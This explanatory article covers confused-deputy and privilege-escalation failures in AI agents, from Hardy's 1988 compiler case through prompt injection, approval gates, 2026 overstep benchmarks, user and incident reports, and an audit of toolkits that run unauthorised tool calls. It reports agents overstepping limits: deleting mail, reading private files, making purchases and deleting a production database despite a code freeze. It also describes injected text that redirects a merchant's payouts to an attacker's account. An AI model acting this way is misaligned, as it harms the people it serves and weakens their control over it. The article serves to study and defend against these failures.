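# Privilege escalation and confused-deputy failures in AI agents that work under approval

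## What is a confused deputy, and why do AI agents become one?

A confused deputy is a computer program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from computer security and describes one kind of privilege escalation, which means gaining or using more authority than anyone granted. Typically, the program makes a request it is permitted to make and the system checks and allows it, so the wrong party benefits without anyone breaking into the system or stealing a password.

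The confused deputy problem is decades older than AI agents, but agents are unusually prone to it. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, payment services and internal databases, and much of the text that agents read comes from strangers.

### Hardy's compiler

The story comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy called it "nearly true" and placed it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into code a machine can run. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could also name a file to receive debugging output.

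Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in that directory. The directory also contained BILL, the file that held the billing records.

One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had its home files license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

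It is hard to say which piece of software was at fault. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them all. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse BILL in particular, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct until the staff added the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

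Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's rights because the customer ran it, and it had the license from Tymshare. The programmers meant it to use the customer's rights to write the debugging output and the license to write the statistics. But a request to open a file specified only a name and an operation, so the compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

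Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use before making a request. Under the customer's authority, the attempt to open BILL would have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

### Ambient authority, access lists and capabilities

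Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call the underlying condition ambient authority, which they define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person in front of it is deemed worthy. Unix, which Tymshare's operating system resembled, handles files this way. A program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

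Security engineers often draw up access rights as a table, with a row for each party and a column for each resource. For the Tymshare case it would look like this:

| | Customer's own file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, run by the customer | write | write | write |

An access-control list is one column of the table, stored with the resource, and it lists the parties who may use that resource. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program carries its own references to the things it may use. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object named in it.

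Miller and colleagues wrote their paper partly to show that the two arrangements differ, even though they appear to hold the same information. Under an access-control list, a program names the resource it wants, and the system separately looks up whether the program has the right to use it. In the Tymshare table, the system checks the compiler's row, where the entry under BILL is "write", although the name came from a customer whose own entry is "none". A capability, in the sense Miller and colleagues prefer, is a reference that both identifies the resource and carries the right to use it.

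Capabilities would have prevented the overwrite. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT, and the compiler would have used only that capability to record statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would have supplied a capability for the output file. The customer had no capability for BILL and so could not have supplied one, and knowing the file's name would not have helped. The compiler would not have needed to check file names.

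Ordinary Unix machines can do something close to this. In an example from a University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only a file descriptor, the number a running program uses to refer to an open file. The launcher has little authority of its own, so a customer has little to misuse.

Separate keys alone are a weaker remedy. Miller and colleagues point out that a program holding labelled keys for different purposes is safe only if it uses each key for its intended purpose. If it tries every key until one works, it has the same problem as the compiler.

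Capabilities also provably fail to stop some confused-deputy attacks. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) uses a small model programming language to define what it means for a program to be free of these attacks. Capabilities stop the compiler case, where the outsider explicitly designates the resource, but not every case where the outsider's influence is implicit, such as when outside data helps decide what a program does with references it already holds. The paper identifies restrictions on programs that would make capabilities sufficient, but they leave the language useless for almost any practical purpose. Tracking provenance, meaning which party's data influenced a value, gives the same protection with fewer restrictions. This matters for agents because nearly everything they do depends on text that somebody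 else wrote.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is better known for its eight design principles, two of which apply directly to deputies. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage when something goes wrong. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

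The home files license broke this rule because it gave the compiler access to a whole directory when it needed only one file. A license for STAT alone would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics. Hardy reminds anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't make the deputy harder to confuse.

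Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two further requirements from the principle. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. Tymshare's operating system did check the compiler's request, but it failed the first of these requirements because it identified only the program that made the request and did not keep track of the person who had chosen the file.

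### From the compiler to the agent

A language model only produces text. It acts through a harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and applies permission rules. A tool call is a request by the model to run a named function with particular argument values, such as a recipient and an amount. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, waits while the harness runs the call, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model's context is everything it reads at a given step, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, files and the results of earlier calls. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

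An assistant that answers a small shop's mail might be able to read the mailbox and use a payment key, a secret that the payment company accepts as proof that a request comes from the shop. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) analyses systems of this kind, assuming that an outsider controls some of the content the agent reads but none of the code. A message in the mailbox could contain text that leads the model to call the payment tool and change the account that receives the shop's income. If the harness checks only that the tool exists and that the account number has the right format, it runs the call. The key is valid, so the payment company makes the change.

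This case closely matches Hardy's, with the assistant in the role of the compiler and the payment key in the role of the home files license. The account number in the message corresponds to the file name BILL, because an outsider chose it and the deputy used its own right to act on it. The key is also ambient authority if the harness attaches it to every payment call, regardless of whose request the call carries out.

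Recent papers use the term for two somewhat different situations. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it when a genuine, logged-in user asks for something that the agent is allowed to access but the user is not, which is almost exactly Tymshare's case. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it when injected content steers an agent towards an attacker's goal. The agent has the authority to act, but nobody entitled to direct it intended that use. The shop assistant is an example of the second situation, where the sender of the message need not be a user of the system.

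### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

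Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection, a much older flaw in which a visitor types text into a website form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, and training it to favour instructions from certain sources only makes errors less likely. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so designers should focus on limiting what a misled model can do.

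The compiler's programmers had settled in advance which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, but the system lost track of whose right went with which purpose. An agent can fail in the same way, and it can also fail earlier, by mistaking a document's text for its principal's wish. Lan and colleagues describe the classic deputy's ambiguity as being about which principal the program serves, and the agent's as being about what the principal intended.

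The added confusion weakens Hardy's remedy but does not make it worthless. Hardy could rely on the compiler to use the STAT capability for statistics because a programmer had written it that way. In an agent, the model decides what each tool is for as it runs, partly based on outside text. If the shop's assistant needs to pay refunds, it must have some right to pay, and a misleading message can affect how the model uses that right even when every reference is unforgeable. Capabilities still limit which accounts and files the agent can reach, and several current defences build on them. David C relays a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no access to the payment tool.

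### Approval gates

Most deployed agents have approval gates on top of their technical limits. At these gates, an action waits for a decision by someone or something other than the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the two layers. A sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to, and an approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask.

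Four kinds of gate are common. The simplest is a fixed rule. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write rules that allow a type of action, deny it or require the user's approval first, and the harness enforces them regardless of what the model has read. The second gate is the approval prompt, which shows the user the proposed command. The user can accept it once, refuse it or, in many cases, accept it and stop further prompts about similar commands. Some of these standing approvals carry over into later sessions, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be suspicious of remembered checks of this kind. The third gate is an automated reviewer, a separate model that can take the user's place in approving or denying the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's version blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, while OpenAI's reviewer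 for Codex also takes the user's intent into account. The fourth gate is review by a second person, as in software teams where a colleague reads each change before it joins the main code. OpenAI advises users to treat Codex's suggestions like any other such change.

Review by a second person follows an older principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege in 1975. Their example was a bank deposit box that takes two keys. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. Review protects against an agent's mistakes in the same way only if the reviewer can judge the action independently of the agent. A reviewer who knows only the agent's description of an action relies on the same model that the outsider's text may have misled.

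## What counts as exceeding authority, and how often do agents do it?

To count how often agents exceed their authority, researchers first have to decide what that authority was. A permission is what the technical system allows an agent to do. An authorisation is what the principal has agreed the agent may do, and it can be much narrower. Administrators record permissions in tables and settings that software can check, as they did at Tymshare, but principals usually give authorisation in a sentence or two of ordinary language and leave most of it unsaid.

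Researchers published several definitions of exceeding authority in 2026 that disagree even about simple cases. Measured rates range from well under 1% of runs in one benchmark to about 60% in another. Much of that spread comes from differences in what research teams counted and how they chose tasks.

### Three definitions

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from least privilege. They write *q* for the user's request and *T_q* for the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. An action *τ* is either a tool call, including its argument values, or a message to another agent. An agent escalates its privilege whenever it takes an action outside the set:

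*τ* ∉ *T_q*

Ji and colleagues call *T_q* "oracle-defined", meaning they assume a source that always knows the right answer. They acknowledge that defenders often don't know *T_q* in advance, and their own defence relies on security policies instead.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a notation for the Tymshare kind of confused deputy. The set *R* contains a pair (*s*, *s′*) whenever *s* may access *s′*. An agent that reaches some resource at a user's request is a confused deputy if

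(user, resource) ∉ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

What the user meant plays no part in this comparison. Software could make it by looking up two entries in a table.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe each task by an authorisation contract, *A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*). *I* is the principal's instruction, *C* is a list of criteria for completing the task, and *O* is a list of specific actions that fall outside the authorisation. A run is out of authorisation if the agent performs at least one action in *O*, even if the run also meets a criterion in *C* and the action causes no harm. They borrow this idea from the law of agency, under which an agent has a basic duty to stay within the scope the principal granted.

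### The salary request and the deleted promotions

The definitions in these papers differ widely, as two cases show. In the first, an employee who has no access to the company's HR database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, so it answers. In the second, a user, Emily, asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotional emails, though she loses nothing important.

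| Does the agent exceed its authority? | Salaries shown | Promotions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Action outside the minimal set | No | Yes |
| Agent may reach what the user may not | Yes | No |
| Action on the contract's list | Depends on who the principal is | Yes |

The agent cannot show the salaries without querying the database, so the query belongs to *T_q* and the first definition allows it. Ji and colleagues presumably would not want this result, since in one of their examples a house guest exploits an agent to open the owner's front door. But the oracle could exclude the salary query only by checking the employee's rights, which the definition does not mention.

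The contract similarly has no entry for the principal's own rights, so if the employee is the principal, the instruction covers the query. But one could reasonably treat the company as the principal, since it deployed the agent. Its contract could then forbid showing salaries to staff outside HR.

The agent had to read Emily's emails to make suggestions but did not have to delete any, so the deletion is outside *T_q* and meets Ji and colleagues' definition. Their threat model excludes the case, however, because they assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, and no attacker was involved.

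Emily may delete her own mail, so her agent is not a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* instead classifies what it did as capability misuse. The function *H_a* is 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. Capability misuse occurs when *H_a* = 0 for an action the agent has permission to take, while the whole run is still on task. If the whole run departs from the objective, it is task drift. Both categories depend on an oracle, as *T_q* does.

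Checking the employee's access rights would have stopped the agent from showing the salaries, but the same check would have allowed the deletion, because both Emily and her agent had the right to delete.

The first definition is also broader. If Emily's agent had checked her calendar before making its suggestions, and the oracle considered this unnecessary, the check would be privilege escalation under the first definition. Under the contract, it would count only if someone had put it on the list. Measuring against minimal sets will therefore tend to yield more violations than measuring against contracts, even in the same runs.

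### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues used their contracts to build a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its principal's instruction, drawing on forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task with simulated services, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. The resulting 286 tasks cover ten areas, including finance, healthcare and software development.

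The agent could complete every task without exceeding its authority, but no access control enforced that limit. Each task also contained some pressure to overstep, usually an ordinary one such as a vague instruction, an expired instruction still in memory, or a proper procedure that took more steps than a shortcut. In 118 tasks the pressure was malicious, for example an instruction that an outsider had planted in a document. The agent could message its principal, played by another model, at any time. The principal refused any proposal that exceeded the agent's authority but never mentioned the limits of that authority unprompted.

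Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, which gave 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authorisation in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate was about the same in completed runs, at 19.1%, and configurations that completed more tasks overstepped no more or less often than others. In one run, the user asked for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and continued until it ran out of steps.

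More reasoning barely changed the average rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes are small but statistically significant, and each went in the same direction in all three harnesses. Developers cannot assume that a model will respect boundaries better if it reasons for longer.

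The agents also did not reliably hold back when overstepping would do damage. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety, privacy or similar interests. The rate of overstepping was 17.9% with such harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Over a third of all the overstepping occurred in tasks without direct harm, so a benchmark that scores only harm would have missed it.

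In another 87 pairs of tasks, one task contained a malicious injection and the other an ordinary pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure, and all four models showed the same pattern. Agents therefore escalate even without hostile input. Prompt injection may still be the greater danger, because the planted texts were part of the prepared tasks, while a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

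Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted their principal before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and area, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower in runs with a consultation. This association may not be causal, because some tasks may have a more obvious boundary, and an agent that notices it may be more likely both to ask and to hold back. The simulated principal was also consistent and always available, unlike real people.

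The agent contacted its principal at some point in 313 of the runs in which it overstepped its authority. In 214 of these (68.4%), it asked only after it had first overstepped.

### What the 19.2% measures

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That is true of tasks like the ones they tested, but they built every task from a known failure and included some pressure to overstep. Most everyday requests contain no such pressure, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. The 44 original cases also came from public English-language sources, so they include only failures that people noticed and wrote about.

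Other features of the benchmark could make the figure too low. It counts only the actions listed in a contract, so an agent could overstep in an unforeseen way and still pass. Runs stopped after about five minutes or 35 turns, which excludes anything that develops over days of work. When each configuration attempted 30 of the tasks three times, 24.3% of the configuration-task pairs included at least one overstep. Someone who delegates the same kind of job every week therefore faces a higher risk than the single-run rate suggests.

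A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether each run contained a forbidden action. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with the model on 97. In one disagreement, the user had asked the agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person counted the extra details as overstepping, but the model did not.

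An error rate of about 3% is small compared with 19.2%, but it is about as large as the effects of reasoning effort on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. It would distort comparisons between models if the errors favoured one of them. The judge comes from the same company as Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both helped write the tasks they later attempted. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of models.

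### Why other benchmarks find other rates

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much more overstepping. Their benchmark has 648 tasks with no attacker, and each offers a proper route and a tempting shortcut. In their opening illustration, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email, which requires only the contact record already in the agent's context. The agent also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting more data than the task allowed.

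How the tasks were selected explains part of this. Two models attempted each candidate task four times, and a task passed automatic screening only if at least two of the eight attempts overstepped. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of all 13. Cao and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The overstepping was usually avoidable, since on 86% of the tasks they analysed at least one run completed the job without it. But people who checked a random sample of 20 tasks found the compliant route feasible in only 70%.

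Models that completed more of these tasks also overstepped more, a pattern that AuthorizationBench did not show. Weak models account for much of it. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it also completed only 27% of tasks, and an agent that does little has few opportunities to overstep. AuthorizationBench included only four models, most of which completed about 95% of tasks, so it was unlikely to show this pattern.

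*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 harmless requests. In one, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains junk files and an old backup file with the only copy of a system's passwords. The paper's definition is narrower than one based on the minimal set. An action counts as exceeding authority if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a sensitive location, so reading an irrelevant but ordinary file does not count.

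Rates in this study ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and the product around the model mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. OpenHands, which pauses to ask whether it should continue, never exceeded 4.5%, while rates for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI were at least 5.4%. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the averages for the three harnesses were within two percentage points. The studies probably differ because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions possible in every harness, whereas Qu and colleagues compared products that differ in when they stop to ask.

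They also tested the effect of wording by running the same tasks with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. Claude Code's rate was 0.0% with the statement and 17.1% without it. The agent could keep to a boundary when the prompt stated it but often failed to infer one. Benchmarks that state the boundary in the prompt will therefore produce reassuring results that may not apply to users who leave it out.

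*SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping on 19.51% of harmless coding tasks. AuthorizationBench's figure is 19.2%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because *SNARE* uses scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour.

### Judging an action and taking it

All these benchmarks need someone to decide where an agent's authority ends, and people disagree about it. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer science students label 156 short scenarios by whether an agent should take the proposed action, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three students agreed on 79 of the scenarios.

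In 12 scenarios the agent proposed something the user had not requested, such as moving a meeting when the user had only asked it to review the calendar. A majority of the students would still have let the agent act in eight of these scenarios. That is more lenient than the minimal-set definition, and probably more lenient than Emily. If three people with similar training disagree this much, nobody can confidently infer *T_q* from a request.

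Pochampally put the same scenarios to ten models, which were far stricter than the students about unrequested actions. When the instruction no longer asked for the action, each model's rate of choosing to act fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the students' share of votes for acting fell by about 28 points.

These judgments depended on how Pochampally presented the decision. He gave the models 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including a menu of options, the same menu in a different order and an open question. The rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act varied by only 4.2 points across the formats, but GPT-OSS-20B's varied by 52.5. For a model like GPT-OSS-20B, a rate measured in one format is a poor guide to what it would do in another.

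Pochampally also turned the 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model stopped to ask the user less often in the tasks than it had when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The reason is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgments in several ways, including that the model had to come up with the action itself and that nothing mentioned permission. Still, developers who test a model only by asking it about proposed actions may overestimate how often it will check with its user.

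When an agent asked a simple permission question, a plain "yes" was enough for it to go ahead in 117 of 120 cases. This worked less well when the question also offered an alternative or asked for information.

Scores for agreement with people can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a crude rule based on certain warning words, and it matched the students' labels more often than eight of the ten models did. But he also tested it on 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo the action, and the rule gave different decisions within only 9 of the pairs. He wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show the weakness of agreement scores.

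Written rules largely removed the difficulty. Three models given an explicit policy made the right decision at least 97% of the time, which is consistent with the effect of the consent statement on Claude Code. But these were short, artificial tests of only three models, and users of deployed agents often complain that their agents ignore explicit instructions.

### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find descriptions of agents handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect, and it identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The table gives the categories most relevant to authority.

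| Reported failure | Count | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Went beyond its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Delegated too much to other agents | 42 | 0.6% |

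Ignoring an instruction does not always exceed an agent's authority, since the instruction may concern style or method. Excluding ignored instructions and complaints about needless questions leaves 956 failures, about 14% of the total. Complaints that an agent acted without asking outnumbered complaints that it asked needless questions by more than three to one.

The percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and nobody counted the tasks that went well. People are more likely to post when something unusual or infuriating has happened. Most of the largest communities in the sample were about coding or running models at home. The language model that sorted the posts also missed about a third of the failures that people identified in a validation sample.

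Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 of them rating each type of failure. How often these users had experienced a type of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. They also expected the most serious failures, including acting without permission and bypassing controls, to be the hardest to notice. Users cannot report overstepping they never notice, so self-selected reports may undercount the most serious cases.

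Incident databases have a similar bias towards events that attract attention. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public collections. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In 44 incidents, authority a user had granted for one purpose extended to other purposes.

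Such boundary violations appeared in about 38% of incidents both when the user was involved at each step and when the system worked largely on its own. Wang and colleagues define "agent" broadly, though, and include chatbots, voice assistants and an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. They use their counts to describe what gets reported and draw no conclusions about how often agents fail. In one case they include, a company founder had explicitly told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a freeze, but the agent deleted the company's production database.

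## Why does the software around the model carry out an unauthorised call?

When an agent oversteps, the model has proposed a tool call and the harness has run it. Most harnesses check a call before running it, but usually only that the tool exists and the call is well formed. Often no part of the software checks whether anyone authorised the call.

### Choosing the tools and checking the call

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two controls that developers often treat as one. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has. Per-call authorisation determines, before each call runs, whether the agent may make it with these values, for this principal and in this session. "Capability" is used here in its everyday sense, not for the unforgeable references of capability systems.

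Suppose a shop's owner wants an assistant to issue only the refunds that the shop owes. With gating alone, the owner can either give the assistant the refund tool or withhold it. An assistant with the tool can propose any amount for any payment, but whether the shop owes a refund depends on the payment and the amount in each call.

Developers can choose the tools once, when they build the agent, but the model produces the values it passes to those tools as it works, so software has to check the values each time.

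### From the model's output to the payment

Mellafe Zuvic's main example is the misled assistant that changes where a merchant's income goes. The model's output names the tool `update_payout_account` and gives the new account as `acct_ATTACKER_999`. A typical harness then does the following:

1. It parses the output into a tool name and a set of argument values.
2. It looks up the name in a table of the tools that the developer supplied, and finds it.
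3. It compares the values with the tool's schema, which describes the arguments the tool takes and the type of each one. The schema asks for text, and the account number is text.
4. It runs the tool's function with those values.
5. The function attaches the merchant's payment key and sends the request to the payment company, which recognises the key and changes the account.

The harness checks the call against the schema and then runs the function, without first checking whether the call was authorised. It could do so between those two steps, when it has the exact values and nothing has happened yet. Without that check, the model's request to use an account is also the only evidence that someone authorised its use.

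The payment company can reduce the problem by limiting what the key can do. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, anyone with a full secret key can do anything in a Stripe account, while a restricted key has only the permissions its owner selects. If a refund assistant's key had no permission to change account settings, the assistant couldn't use it to change them. But the key must permit refunds, and Mellafe Zuvic points out that this kind of permission doesn't authorise individual transactions.

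### The audit of three toolkits

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic examined whether three toolkits for building agents include the missing check. Two of the toolkits, LangChain (treated together with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are frameworks that give developers a ready-made harness. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects agents to Stripe's payment services.

The audit examined public source code to determine whether, after the model emits a call, the software checks the concrete argument values against an authorisation policy before carrying out the call. A check counted only if it was deterministic, meaning that the same call under the same conditions always gets the same answer, and failed closed, meaning that an error in the check blocks the call. The audit names the exact commits (recorded snapshots of the code) so that others can inspect the same lines.

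| Toolkit | Version examined | Controls provided by default | Check on whether the values are authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain / LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c / bdb323e | List of tools, type check in common cases | None by default |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | List of tools, description of argument types | None by default |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | List of allowed actions, limits of the API key | None in the public code |

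LangChain and LangGraph run calls through separate routes, but both look up the tool by name and then run it. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run when a call occurs, but a callback's return value does not reliably block the call. LlamaIndex follows much the same steps and returns a "not found" result if the model names a tool that doesn't exist. Stripe's toolkit forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values as the model supplied them.

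Mellafe Zuvic also ran the payout call through LangChain, using real LangChain tools and a mock merchant account. A fixed output replaced the model, so the test was repeatable and only the harness could stop the call. LangChain's normal route applied the attacker's account. A companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result. The finding about Stripe's toolkit is based on the code alone.

He attacked no live service and did not report a CVE, the public identifier for a specific software vulnerability. He describes the missing check as a documented design choice that the developers of these toolkits could improve. He doesn't claim to have invented per-call authorisation, and he credits an earlier system, MiniScope, with related work. Stripe also runs a remote server for agents, but he could not inspect its internal code.

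The audit also cannot show how many products are vulnerable, because a developer who writes a payout function can check the account inside that function, and the framework's code would look the same whether or not they did. The confused-deputy problem arises when a developer gives an agent consequential tools and relies on the framework's default route to run them.

The gap extends beyond these three toolkits. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard through which agents find and call tools. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that MCP has no built-in point at which software checks a call against a policy before the call runs. Microsoft and Mellafe Zuvic were each presenting a toolkit to fill the gap, so both had a reason to emphasise the problem, but anyone can check the published code and the standard.

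### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

The missing check matters more if models often propose unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion benchmark in which 27 models were given planted text containing a request for a dangerous action. A model failed a trial if it issued the unauthorised call or produced a marker showing that it had followed the planted text. The mean failure rate was 0.603 for 12 low-cost models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models.

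Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air failed every trial, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed none and GLM-5.2 failed 8.7%. Both groups included models with high failure rates, and the source gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Mellafe Zuvic sorted the models by cost and suitability for heavy agent traffic. He infers that businesses are likely to use the cheaper ones for such work, but he has no data on which models they run.

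In separate paired tests, the wording of the planted text greatly affected how often models attempted the action. Mistral Large attempted it in 2.7% of trials when the request was crude and in 45.9% when it was presented as part of the user's task. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. A developer who tries a few crude injections and sees them fail has therefore learned little about the model. These tests used single-turn scenarios and texts written by one author. The pattern also did not hold for the Latin American model Latam-GPT in Spanish, where the rate fell from 24% to 4%, although formatting problems may explain some of the drop.

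*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested 19 models with other tasks and attacks. A language model classified 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, and a simpler automatic rule classified 15.4%. No model refused outright in more than 1.0% of runs. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs but often carried out the planted instructions too, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would have seen nothing wrong.

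An attempt is not a breach. In Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark the harness blocked real effects, so no money moved and no real secret escaped. For an attempt to succeed in practice, the harness must run the call, the credential must permit it and the outside service must accept it. For a given attack,

*P*(breach) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(the action takes effect | attempt).

The first factor depends mainly on the model and the attack, and the second on the software and credentials around the model. With a default harness and a powerful enough key, the second factor can be close to 1. Every trial contained an attack, so 0.603 is not the chance that a low-cost agent will misbehave on an ordinary day.

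*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) measured attempts and executions separately. Its design requires a signed, expiring token for high-risk calls, and the software that runs the tools verifies the token. When the context contained a forged record, GPT-4.1 mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4% of trials, and GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it in all of them, but none of these calls ran. For the same three models, 97.5% to 98.2% of authorised deletions succeeded.

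The result was zero because the software rejects every call without a valid token. It does not show that the models became more careful. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted the call, so its trials did not test the token check.

### The payout call in ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own fix is ScopeGate, a program that allows or denies each proposed call before the tool runs. It decides without a language model, by comparing the call with a policy written by the operator, the business that runs the agent. In the example, the policy lists the payout tool and a verified set of accounts containing only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

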